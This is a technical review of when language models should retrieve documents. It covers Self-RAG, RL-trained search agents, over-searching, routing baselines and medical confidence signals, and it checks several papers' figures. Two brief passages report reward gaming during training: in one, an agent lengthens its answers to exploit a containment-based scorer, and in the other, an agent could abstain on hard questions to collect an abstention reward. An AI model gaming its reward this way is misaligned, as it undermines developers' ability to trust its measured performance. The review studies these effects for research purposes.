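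These labels don't depend on what the trained model knows. GPT-4 judged whether a text needs factual support, which separates a question about history from a request for a personal essay. The logo question needs factual support, so the trained model would probably output "yes" even if it can answer the question correctly only without documents.

Self-RAG nevertheless improved accuracy. On 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9%, compared with 48.7% for the same base model trained on the same examples without markers and given retrieved passages. Much of the gain probably came from choosing among passages, because accuracy on PopQA fell sharply when the system always used the top-ranked one.

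### Self-Routing RAG: retrieve, or write out what the model knows

*Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) based the labels on the model's own performance. Before any search, the model chooses whether to retrieve from Wikipedia or write a short passage from memory, and then answers from that text. Self-Route, by contrast, always retrieves and then decides whether to read the full document.

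Earlier methods labelled training questions by comparing the model's answer using documents with its direct answer without them. This comparison understates how much the model can answer without documents, because a model can often recall more when it writes out intermediate steps. For example, a model asked when Radiohead's singer was born may give the correct date only after writing the singer's name.

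Wu and colleagues labelled each training question with a preferred source, either the model's memory or Wikipedia. They had the model write five passages from memory, retrieved five from Wikipedia, and ranked all ten by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after reading each one. The preferred source was the one that supplied at least three of the top five passages. Averaged over three models, this was memory for 46.9% of the 53,042 training questions.

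In a pilot test with Llama 2 7B, letting the model write passages from memory changed the preferred source from retrieval to memory for 16% of Natural Questions examples and over 30% in three other datasets. These figures somewhat favor memory because the pilot used the correct answer to pick the most helpful of several written passages, but allowed only one attempt at answering directly without a passage.

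Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to name the preferred source, to write the best of its five passages when that source is memory, and to answer from the best passage. The second stage adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse text. Here the pair is the most helpful written passage, c⁺, and the least helpful, c⁻. The loss is

−log σ( β log [p(c⁺|q) / p_ref(c⁺|q)] − β log [p(c⁻|q) / p_ref(c⁻|q)] )

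where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage, σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model makes the helpful passage more likely, and the unhelpful one less likely, than the frozen copy does.

Training also changes what the model can answer, so the choices it learned may be out of date by the end. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the finished model on the training questions again and recorded which source worked better for each. For a new question, the system finds the 30 most similar training questions and multiplies the model's probability of retrieving by the share of those 30 for which retrieval was better. If the probability is 0.6 and retrieval was better for 9 of the 30, the product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The system would then retrieve with Llama 2, whose threshold is 0.1,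 but not with the other two models, whose threshold is 0.2.

The table gives average accuracy on PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth (checking health claims) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Model | Untrained, always retrieve | Trained, always retrieve | Trained, model chooses | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 64% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 61.4% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 55% |
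| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 67% |

The full method scored 10.5, 8.2 and 3.8 points higher than the same models did before training, when they always retrieved. But for Llama and Phi, most of that gain came from training the model to answer better. Letting the trained model choose its source added only 1.2 to 2.3 points.

Letting the models choose whether to retrieve helped only on PubHealth and ARC-Challenge. On PopQA and TriviaQA, all three trained models scored 0.1 to 0.5 points lower when they chose than when they always retrieved. The method seems better at detecting types of task where Wikipedia is of little use than at detecting individual questions where it is. With Llama 2, its AUROC for detecting questions where retrieval gave the better context averaged 0.570 across the four datasets. Self-RAG's was 0.497, no better than guessing, although its labels were not designed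 to predict this.

When Wu and colleagues built the labels without written passages, Llama 2 retrieved for 96% of questions and its average accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.0%.

### Why rewarding right answers encourages needless searches

A search agent is a model that reasons, sends a query and reads the results, repeating these steps until it answers. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In Search-R1, a common baseline from 2025, the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025).

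Four invented attempts at one question show the effect. The last two columns subtract 0.1 from the reward for each search.

| Searches | Answer | Reward | Compared with average | Reward with penalty | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 1 | +0.25 | 1.0 | +0.35 |
| 1 | Right | 1 | +0.25 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | +0.25 | 0.7 | +0.05 |
| 0 | Wrong | 0 | −0.75 | 0.0 | −0.65 |

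Without the penalty, training reinforces the attempt with three searches as much as the one with none. On harder questions, attempts that search are right more often, so training makes the model more likely to search in general, and nothing reduces that likelihood on easy questions.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained an agent with a reward for the answer alone. By the 50th training step, it searched in nearly every attempt. Eventually, nearly half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested a Search-R1 agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. It searched for every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them without searching.

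A fixed penalty creates a different problem, because it can teach the agent to guess before it has learned to search well. By the earlier rule, p₁ − p₀ > C / V, a penalty of 0.1 makes a search worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. But p₁ depends on how well the agent can search, and early in training it searches badly. If two searches raise its chance of being right from 5% to 15%, they add 0.10 to the expected reward but incur 0.20 in penalties, so training favors guessing. In Tang and colleagues' test, a fixed penalty gave lower accuracy than no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

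### Penalising only needless searches

Tang and colleagues designed SAAS to penalise a search only when there is evidence that the agent did not need it. For each training question, the agent makes one group of attempts with search and another without.

- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search costs the agent part of its reward.
- If none of those attempts is right but some attempts with search are, only searches beyond the fewest used in any right attempt have a cost.
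- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a wrong guess never scores better than a right answer just by skipping a search. It starts only after accuracy has stopped improving under the answer-only reward. Requiring two right attempts guards against luck. When one was enough, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 45.8% to 43.1%. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered it to 40.9%.

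The next table gives averages on seven question sets for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. StepSearch and HiPRAG also use reinforcement learning, with rewards for individual search steps. The last column covers only questions that the agent could answer from memory.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Known questions searched anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
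| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

SAAS used less than half as many searches as HiPRAG, and its average score was 1.1 points lower. The gap was larger on Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. SAAS still searched for nearly half of the questions it could answer by itself.

R1-Searcher++, from Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, uses a bonus instead of a penalty. Among the right attempts at a question, those with the fewest searches earn an extra

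min(2σ², η)

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches and η is a cap. In the four attempts above, the search counts are 0, 1, 3 and 0, so σ² is 1.5 and the bonus is 3.0 before the cap. If every attempt uses the same number of searches, the bonus is zero. A right answer that needed several searches keeps its full reward of 1, so the agent has less reason to guess.

Song and colleagues also trained the agent on the contents of useful documents it had retrieved, so that it could later recall them without a search. On multi-hop questions, the method beat a strong baseline by up to 4.3% and used 42.9% fewer searches than ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of that reduction may come from the added knowledge rather than from better decisions about when to search. The scoring also had a flaw. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, so the agent began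 to write longer answers, until the researchers marked anything over ten words as wrong.

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, does not count searches. It first trains a model to answer both with and without search. It then samples several answers to each question without search and trains the model to predict whether enough of them are right. The model writes out its reasons before deciding, so a user can read why it did or didn't search. AdaSearch made better decisions about when to search than the other adaptive methods in the comparison, but its answers were slightly less accurate than those from always searching. Like label A in Adaptive-RAG, its training label does not identify questions that the model would answer correctly on its own but incorrectly with retrieved documents.

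### Too little evidence

Discouraging searches can also leave an agent relying on facts it remembers wrongly. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared Search-R1 with IKEA, which gives correct answers a larger reward when they use fewer searches. With 7-billion-parameter agents, IKEA scored higher than Search-R1 on three single-hop sets (an average of 54.0% against 51.5%) but lower on four multi-hop sets (29.9% against 34.2%). Fewer searches may suit questions that need one fact, but a multi-hop question gives the agent more chances to guess a missing fact wrongly.

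Huang and colleagues also measured how often agents reasoned from facts that were not in the retrieved text. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, they found this in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1 and 13.4% for IKEA. They counted these cases whether or not the answer was right, so the rates include correctly recalled facts as well as invented ones.

Their own method, SOAR, lowered the rate to about 4%. For each query, the system runs a search and also gives the model the query alone, without the rest of its reasoning. The model sees the two results side by side, names the source it is using, and is rewarded when its answer matches that source. SOAR averaged 44.8% across the seven sets, compared with 41.5% for Search-R1. It is not designed to reduce the number of searches, and the agent made about 1.6 per question.

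### Over-searching when there is no answer

The training experiments used answerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, also tested unanswerable ones, which make up half of its 1,188 questions. Some ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The correct response to these is to abstain, for example by admitting uncertainty or asking what the user means.

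Nine models answered questions with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points) and lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes 3 (3 billion parameters), which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. For most of these models, the larger problem is that they answer about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

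### Tokens per correctness

Xie and colleagues measure the cost of searching with tokens per correctness (TPC). For each question, they compute

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights reflect typical prices. TPC is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions.

Suppose a model answers ten questions without search, reading 40 tokens and writing 100 for each. TPC counts a token read as a quarter of a token written, so the total for each question is 40/4 + 100 = 110. If five answers are correct, TPC is 1,100 / 5 = 220. Now suppose the model searches once per question, which counts as 500 tokens, and reads 600 tokens and writes 150. The total for each question is then 600/4 + 150 + 500 = 800. If seven answers are correct, TPC is 8,000 / 7 ≈ 1,143.

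A higher TPC does not prove that the searches were wasted. In this example they produced two more correct responses at a cost of 3,450 each, and whether that is too much depends on what a correct response is worth. Over-searching is clearest when cost keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. Xie and colleagues found this with o4-mini when they raised the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at about seven, while TPC continued to rise.

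Noisy documents greatly increased TPC but barely changed the models' results. In a comparison of six models, replacing current Wikipedia with general web text that excluded Wikipedia raised average TPC from 733 to 2,607, a factor of 3.6. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and correct abstention hardly changed. The models apparently kept searching when the first results were poor.

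Abstention was closely linked to what the retrieved documents contained. The six models correctly abstained on unanswerable questions 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write about things that nobody knows.

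Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that need no training. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
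| Add documents indicating that a question has no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Showing the model examples raised correct abstention by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. Just telling the model that it could abstain produced most of this effect and reduced TPC the most. Adding documents did little, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low.

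*BAPO* (2026) addresses the same problem through training. It adds a reward for answering "I don't know" when none of the agent's attempts at a question is right. An agent could exploit this by giving up on hard questions, so the method switches the reward off at times during training, depending on how often the agent abstains and how varied its attempts are.

### Optional retrieval in mathematics

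Giving a model a search tool can change its answers even when it doesn't use the tool. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems under three conditions. In the baseline, the model reasoned step by step without documents. In the second, the prompt always included retrieved text. In the third, the model could search if it needed a formula, definition or similar problem.

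| Problem set | No retrieval | Always retrieve | Optional retrieval | Problems searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 38.8% |

When retrieval was optional, the model was most accurate when it chose not to search, scoring 84.2% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH-500. Shakya and colleagues suggest that the gain came not from the retrieved text but from the act of searching, which makes the model pause and reconsider.

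We can check that explanation against their counts. The model searched on 92 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Compared with the baseline, 57 of these stayed right, 6 went from wrong to right, and 16 went from right to wrong, so the other 13 were wrong both times. Correct answers on the searched problems therefore fell from 73 to 63. Since the model solved about 14 more problems overall, it must have gained about 24 on the problems where it did not search.

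The same is true of MATH-500. Searching helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25, so the whole gain of 32 problems came from problems where the model didn't search. Reflection triggered by a search therefore cannot explain the gain.

The prompt is a more likely cause. The researchers added several instructions to the baseline prompt to offer the search tool, and any of them could have changed how the model reasoned. The option to search may have made the model check its work more carefully, but the experiment cannot separate this from other effects of the new wording. A useful control would keep the new prompt and have the tool return nothing.

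Chance may explain the GSM8K result. By these counts, at least 46 answers changed between the two conditions. With a net gain of 14, McNemar's test is significant at the 5% level (a value above 3.84) only if fewer than about 52 answers changed, which would require that very few unsearched problems went from right to wrong. The published counts also come from the best-performing set-ups, which favours optional retrieval.

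The model scored high on the problems it answered without searching mostly because they were easier. On MATH-500, it searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest. The baseline scored about 53% on the problems the model left unsearched, versus 44.2% overall, so the model's 63.7% on those problems should be compared with 53%. Because the decision not to search reflects difficulty, a system could use it as a confidence signal.

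### A document's value within a longer search

In a multi-step search, a document can be useful without helping to answer the question directly. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, July 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model given only that passage could not answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next query, which found the party.

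To measure how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. For each document the agent read, they removed only that document and reran the search from that point. They calculated the document's value within the search from three effects of removing it: the changes in the final answer's F1, the quality of the next search, and the number of steps. They measured its value on its own as the gain in F1 when a model received just that document with the question.

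The two values were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 across 23,322 observations. About 35.7% of the documents were useful within the search but gave no benefit alone.

The correlation was close to zero partly because only 3.3% of documents helped alone, which left little variation to measure. About 36.9% were useful within the search, so if the two values were unrelated, we would expect 0.967 × 36.9%, or 35.6%, of documents to be useful only within the search. The observed share was 35.7%, so it tells us nothing beyond the lack of correlation. But the correlation was still close to zero when the researchers replaced each document's value alone with its ordinary search-ranking score, which varies much more.

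Some of the measured value within the search may also be noise. Removing a document raised the final answer's F1 by about 2 points on average, and any change to a prompt can change what an agent does next. Rerunning the search with the same documents in a different order would show how much the results vary when no information is lost.

Separate evidence supports the explanation itself. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

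On multi-step questions, any router that keeps or discards each passage according to whether it answers the original question may discard one needed for an intermediate step. For example, it could discard the passage about Lingle and leave the agent without the name it needs. SAAS avoids this by comparing whole attempts with and without search, although its reward does not identify which document made the difference.

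## Testing a retrieval policy against simple baselines

A router can beat one baseline without making good decisions. Even if it can't tell which questions need retrieval, it will beat never retrieving on obscure questions if it nearly always retrieves, and it will beat always retrieving on trivia if it rarely retrieves.

### The comparisons a policy must survive

| Baseline | What a router shows by beating it |
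|---|---|
| Never retrieve | Its searches correct more answers than they spoil |
| Always retrieve | The searches it skips would have spoiled more answers than they corrected |
| Retrieve equally often, but at random | It picks questions better than chance does |
| Best fixed strategy, chosen on other questions | Deciding per question adds something to deciding once for the whole system |
| Oracle router | Nothing, since no router can beat it; the gap shows how much gain is left |

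Researchers often leave out the random baseline, although it takes no extra experiments. If a system retrieves for a randomly chosen share ρ of the questions, its expected accuracy is

(1 − ρ) × accuracy without documents + ρ × accuracy with documents

Suppose a model scores 40% without documents and 60% with them, and a router that retrieves for half the questions scores 52%. The router beats never retrieving by 12 points, but retrieving for a random half of the questions would score 50% on average, so the router's choice of questions added only 2 points.

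The oracle's lead over the better of never and always retrieving equals the share of questions that retrieval helps or the share it hurts, whichever is smaller. Dong and colleagues conclude that choosing per question can add much only when retrieval both corrects and spoils many answers. An oracle can do worse than a fixed policy that isn't among its options. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA with a Wikipedia search, an oracle that could choose only between one passage and five did worse than never retrieving.

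### Counting the cost and fixing the threshold

The number of searches doesn't include the work a router does before deciding whether to retrieve. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this work separately for each type of router.

| Router decides from | Before deciding | If it skips retrieval | If it retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Small classifier | Direct answer | Search and answer with documents |
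| Confidence in the direct answer | Direct answer | Nothing more | Search and second answer |
| Search scores | Search | Direct answer | Answer with documents |
| Confidence and search scores | Direct answer and search | Nothing more | Second answer |

A router of the last type can use documents for only half of its final answers and still run a search for every question.

Qian and colleagues tested seven routers with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 2,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with its own pool of paragraphs, which is easier to search than all of Wikipedia. The routers had to use documents for half the questions.

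On HotpotQA, the model scored 15.4% without documents and 43.4% with them. At exactly half the questions, the best routers scored about 32.7%, random retrieval 27.9% and an oracle 45.9%. The routers therefore chose better than chance, but a system that can afford to search every time should do so. (The random and oracle scores are both about 1.5 points lower than the results for all 2,000 questions imply, so the test questions were probably slightly harder than the rest.)

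On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model scored 21.3% without documents and 28.5% with them, so retrieving for a random half of the questions should score about 24.9%. Four of the seven routers scored 24.9% or 25.0%, including two trained to predict whether documents would help. The best router, which used only the wording of the question, scored 26.4%.

The threshold also needs checking on new questions. Qian and colleagues set each threshold on half the data and applied it unchanged to the other half, over five random splits. On HotpotQA and on MuSiQue, the routers retrieved for more than the intended 50% of questions in 23 of 35 cases. Most excesses were small, but they can affect a close comparison. One router scored 33.8% on HotpotQA while retrieving for 51.6% of questions, and 32.7% when held to exactly 50%.

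A developer with a strict budget can aim lower by a margin

ε = √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of questions used to set the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the developer would set the threshold for 45.7%. This kind of margin cut the same router's retrieval rate to 46.5% and its accuracy to 32.0%.

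Scoring errors also add noise to small differences. Qian and colleagues checked 60 apparent cases of harm by hand and confirmed 52. In a larger check, a language model confirmed 93.3% of the "helped" labels but only 83.8% of the "hurt" ones, so automatic scoring may overstate harm somewhat.

### Thirty-five methods on six question sets

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of retrieval policies, testing 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B. Eight were published systems, and the other 27 used a measure of uncertainty about the direct answer to decide whether to run a single search. They searched Wikipedia with BM25 and used 500 questions from each of six question sets. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

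The next table compares the fixed policies with Adaptive-RAG and with a rule based on the highest token entropy in the direct answer. IRCoT, the multi-step strategy that Adaptive-RAG uses for its hardest questions, is applied here to every question. The oracle, which the paper calls "Ideal", chooses between a direct answer and one search.

| Question set | Never | Always once | Always IRCoT | Entropy rule | Searches by entropy rule | Adaptive-RAG | Oracle |
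|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 50.6% | 0.73 | 49.6% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 26.8% | 31.2% | 1.00 | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 65.0% | 0.22 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 45.4% | 37.6% | 0.95 | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 43.8% | 41.4% | 0.99 | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 14.0% | 16.4% |

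The strongest evidence for the entropy rule comes from TriviaQA, where it beat both never retrieving and always retrieving while searching for 22% of questions. It beat never retrieving by 1.4 points, or 7 questions out of 500. Under McNemar's test, a net gain of 7 is significant only if fewer than 13 questions were answered correctly under one policy and incorrectly under the other, so chance could easily explain the difference.

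On the multi-hop sets, the entropy rule retrieved for at least 95% of questions and scored within half a point of always retrieving. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieval helped on 18.2% of questions (the oracle's score minus that of never retrieving) and hurt on 12.6% (the oracle's score minus that of always retrieving once). A perfect router would therefore have scored 12.6 points more than always retrieving once, the largest possible gain in the comparison, but the entropy rule gained only 0.2.

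On TriviaQA, retrieved documents helped on 10.0% of questions and hurt on 12.6%. The paper's oracle searched for 36% of the questions because it searched whenever the model's direct answer was wrong, even when the documents did not help. Searching only for the 10% that documents helped would have given the same accuracy. So even a perfect measure of what the model knows triggers many useless searches.

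#### Adaptive-RAG's retest

Adaptive-RAG clearly beats both never retrieving and retrieving once on two datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Neither clear gain remains when IRCoT is added to the baselines. Adaptive-RAG then ties with the best fixed strategy on two datasets, loses to it on three, and beats it on MuSiQue by 0.2 points, or one question.

Averages over the six sets show what it does offer, and what the other published systems cost.

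| Policy | Average accuracy | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 32.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| FLARE | 37.0% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Rowen (hybrid version) | 37.4% | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| SeaKR | 37.8% | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Always retrieve once | 38.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy rule | 39.3% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Always use IRCoT | 39.7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
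| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Best fixed strategy for each set | 41.2% | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Adaptive-RAG scored slightly higher than always using IRCoT and ran little more than half as many searches. FLARE, Rowen and SeaKR did worse than retrieving once for every question, and they ran the model at least 3.6 times as often. The last row shows the result of making one retrieval decision for each question set with hindsight, and no method in the table does better. Most of the useful variation in this test is between question sets rather than within them.

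Some of the reported counts of model calls are unreliable. For Adaptive-RAG, the main table lists 2.0 calls on Natural Questions and 1.5 on TriviaQA, while an appendix lists 1.0 and 0.5. A count of 0.5 is impossible because every question needs at least one call to produce an answer. Two other leading rules compare several sampled answers to the same question, but their reported calls equal one plus the number of searches, which leaves out the samples.

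#### Good scores from poor signals

Several published systems barely detected which questions the model could answer without retrieval. On this task, an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Across the six datasets, DRAGIN scored 0.46 to 0.58 and Rowen scored 0.41 to 0.51. Adaptive-RAG reached 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA but 0.49 on TriviaQA. Average token entropy did better, at 0.62 to 0.74.

DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of any method on TriviaQA, 66.6%, even though its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Its gain probably came from writing better search queries or reasoning in several steps, not from better decisions about when to search. SeaKR had the best AUROC of the main methods on TriviaQA, 0.78, but its threshold triggered retrieval for every question, so the signal never affected the decision. Across methods, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between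 AUROC and final accuracy.

The "Best UE" row in their results gives the score of whichever of the 27 uncertainty measures did best on each question set, so it does not show how well any single method performs. Its 66.2% on TriviaQA, for instance, came from a measure that gave no gain over always retrieving on SQuAD, HotpotQA or MuSiQue. A developer would not know in advance which measure would do best. The researchers also tried up to five kinds of classifier on each measure and reported the one with the best final results, which favours every measure somewhat. The standard deviation of most accuracy scores is about 2 points, so the best of many similar methods can look a point or two better by luck.

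#### Moving to other questions

To test transfer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each rule on one question set and applied it to the others. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value, but even a small loss can erase a rule's advantage. On TriviaQA, the entropy rule's accuracy fell by an average of 4.8%, from 65.0% to about 61.9%, which is below the score for never retrieving. On MuSiQue, it rose by 6.4%, to about 10.6%, the same as never retrieving.

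A rule trained on multi-hop questions retrieves nearly every time, which lowers accuracy on TriviaQA. A rule trained on TriviaQA seldom retrieves, which happens to work well on MuSiQue with this model and search.

The published version of the comparison adds a test on 1,659 factual questions from real users of a commercial system, with each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for usefulness. The average score was 0.442 with no retrieval, 0.736 with retrieval every time and 0.743 with an oracle that retrieved only when it helped. The oracle could therefore have added only 0.007 to the score of constant retrieval, but it could have skipped 52% of the searches. The real rules did not come close to saving that many searches while keeping the score as high. One rule skipped 7% of searches and scored 0.732. Another skipped 58% and scored 0.601, compared with about 0.565 for random retrieval at the same rate.

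### Confidence on specialist medical questions

In a November 2026 study of a larger change of domain, She and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. MedQA contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, MMLU-Pro Medical covers health and biology more broadly, and MedXpertQA contains specialist questions with ten options each. They used the margin between the two most likely options as the signal. The AUROC measures how well this margin separates right direct answers from wrong ones.

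| Question set | Direct answer | With documents | Reported change | Helped / hurt | Change implied by those counts | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 23 / 17 | +1.2 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 11 / 13 | −0.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 66 / 13 | +10.6 | 0.506 |

She and colleagues call this a paradox because the confidence signal worked well where retrieval helped little but failed where retrieval helped most. They recommend always retrieving in high-stakes medical settings unless a developer has checked the signal on the same kind of question.

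#### Numbers that do not agree

The difference between the helped and hurt counts should equal the change in accuracy, but it doesn't in any of the three rows. On MedQA, retrieval helped on 23 questions and hurt on 17, a net gain of 6 out of 500, or 1.2 points rather than the reported 2.4. The error is too small to affect the MedXpertQA result, where McNemar's statistic is 53² / 79 = 35.6, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. For the other two sets the statistic is below 1, so there is no good evidence that retrieval changed accuracy.

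The paper also gives three different AUROCs for the same margin on MedXpertQA: 0.506, 0.45 and, for a sample of 200 questions, 0.391. It interprets values below 0.5 as a sign that the model was more confident when wrong. But the 200-question sample contained only about 30 correct answers, so a signal with no predictive value could produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61.

The claim that random retrieval beats routing by confidence comes from the same sample of 200 questions. Random retrieval scored 19.4%, always retrieving scored 27.0%, and routers based on five confidence signals scored between 17.5% and 19.0%. According to the paper's method, each router's score is the best across thresholds from 0 to 1. A threshold of 1 sends practically every question to retrieval, so the best score cannot be far below 27.0%. In a separate analysis of all 500 questions, a threshold of 1 was the best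 and matched always retrieving at 26.0%. The reported router scores must therefore come from some other threshold, and without the retrieval rates, the comparison with random retrieval means little.

#### Knowing the answer is not the same as needing documents

AUROC for correctness measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well it predicts the benefit of retrieval. On MedXpertQA, the model's direct answers were wrong on 426 questions, and documents corrected only 66 of them. A signal that perfectly identified wrong answers would still trigger retrieval for 360 questions where it did not help. A signal that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones might still pick out questions for which the collection has a good document. She and colleagues did not test this possibility.

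Always retrieving already captures the 11.2-point gain on MedXpertQA, so better routing could not have added it. A perfect router could improve on the better fixed policy by at most the smaller of the helped and hurt shares, which is 17 questions (3.4 points) on MedQA, 11 (2.2) on MMLU-Pro Medical and 13 (2.6) on MedXpertQA. By this measure, routing had slightly more to offer on MedQA, where the confidence signal was good, than on MedXpertQA. A poor signal on the specialist questions lowers accuracy by causing the router to skip searches that would have helped, which a developer can avoid by always retrieving.

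The source of the gain is also unclear. All the documents came from the training split of MedQA, which the researchers deliberately chose as a poor match for the other two sets. Oddly, documents for the licensing exam helped most on questions for specialists. A control with random documents would show whether the content of the retrieved documents raised accuracy or the longer prompt changed how the model answered.

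#### Five larger models

She and her colleagues repeated the confidence test on five larger models, using 200 questions per set. Each model rated its own confidence, because token probabilities were not available.

| Model | Direct accuracy, MedQA | Direct accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
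| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 |

For three of the models, stated confidence was informative on MedQA and much less so on MedXpertQA. For DeepSeek and Kimi, stated confidence was close to chance on all three sets, so difficulty does not explain their results. DeepSeek also got only 8 of the 200 MedQA questions wrong, too few to measure AUROC precisely.

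This test cannot confirm the paradox, because the paper does not report these models' accuracy with retrieved documents. Retrieval may help them less than it helped Qwen2.5-32B, which answered far fewer questions correctly without documents, or it may make them less accurate.

The result for Qwen2.5-32B on MedXpertQA holds up under these checks. Documents corrected about five times as many answers as they made wrong, the margin barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and no threshold did better than always retrieving. None of five methods of correcting the confidence scores raised the AUROC above 0.507. A developer who had approved the router because of its AUROC of 0.781 on licensing questions would have lost accuracy on specialist ones. That is a good reason to test a signal on the questions the system will receive, but three question sets are too few to show that confidence generally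 fails as a signal where retrieval helps most.

### When "best fixed" is not the best

Weak baselines can make a router look more accurate than it is. The routers in *RAGRouter-Bench* choose among four ways of retrieving: an ordinary vector search, a search through a graph of linked facts, a hybrid of the two, and repeated searches. A router can also label a question as one that no method will answer. The questions cover Wikipedia articles, novels, legal documents and a medical textbook.

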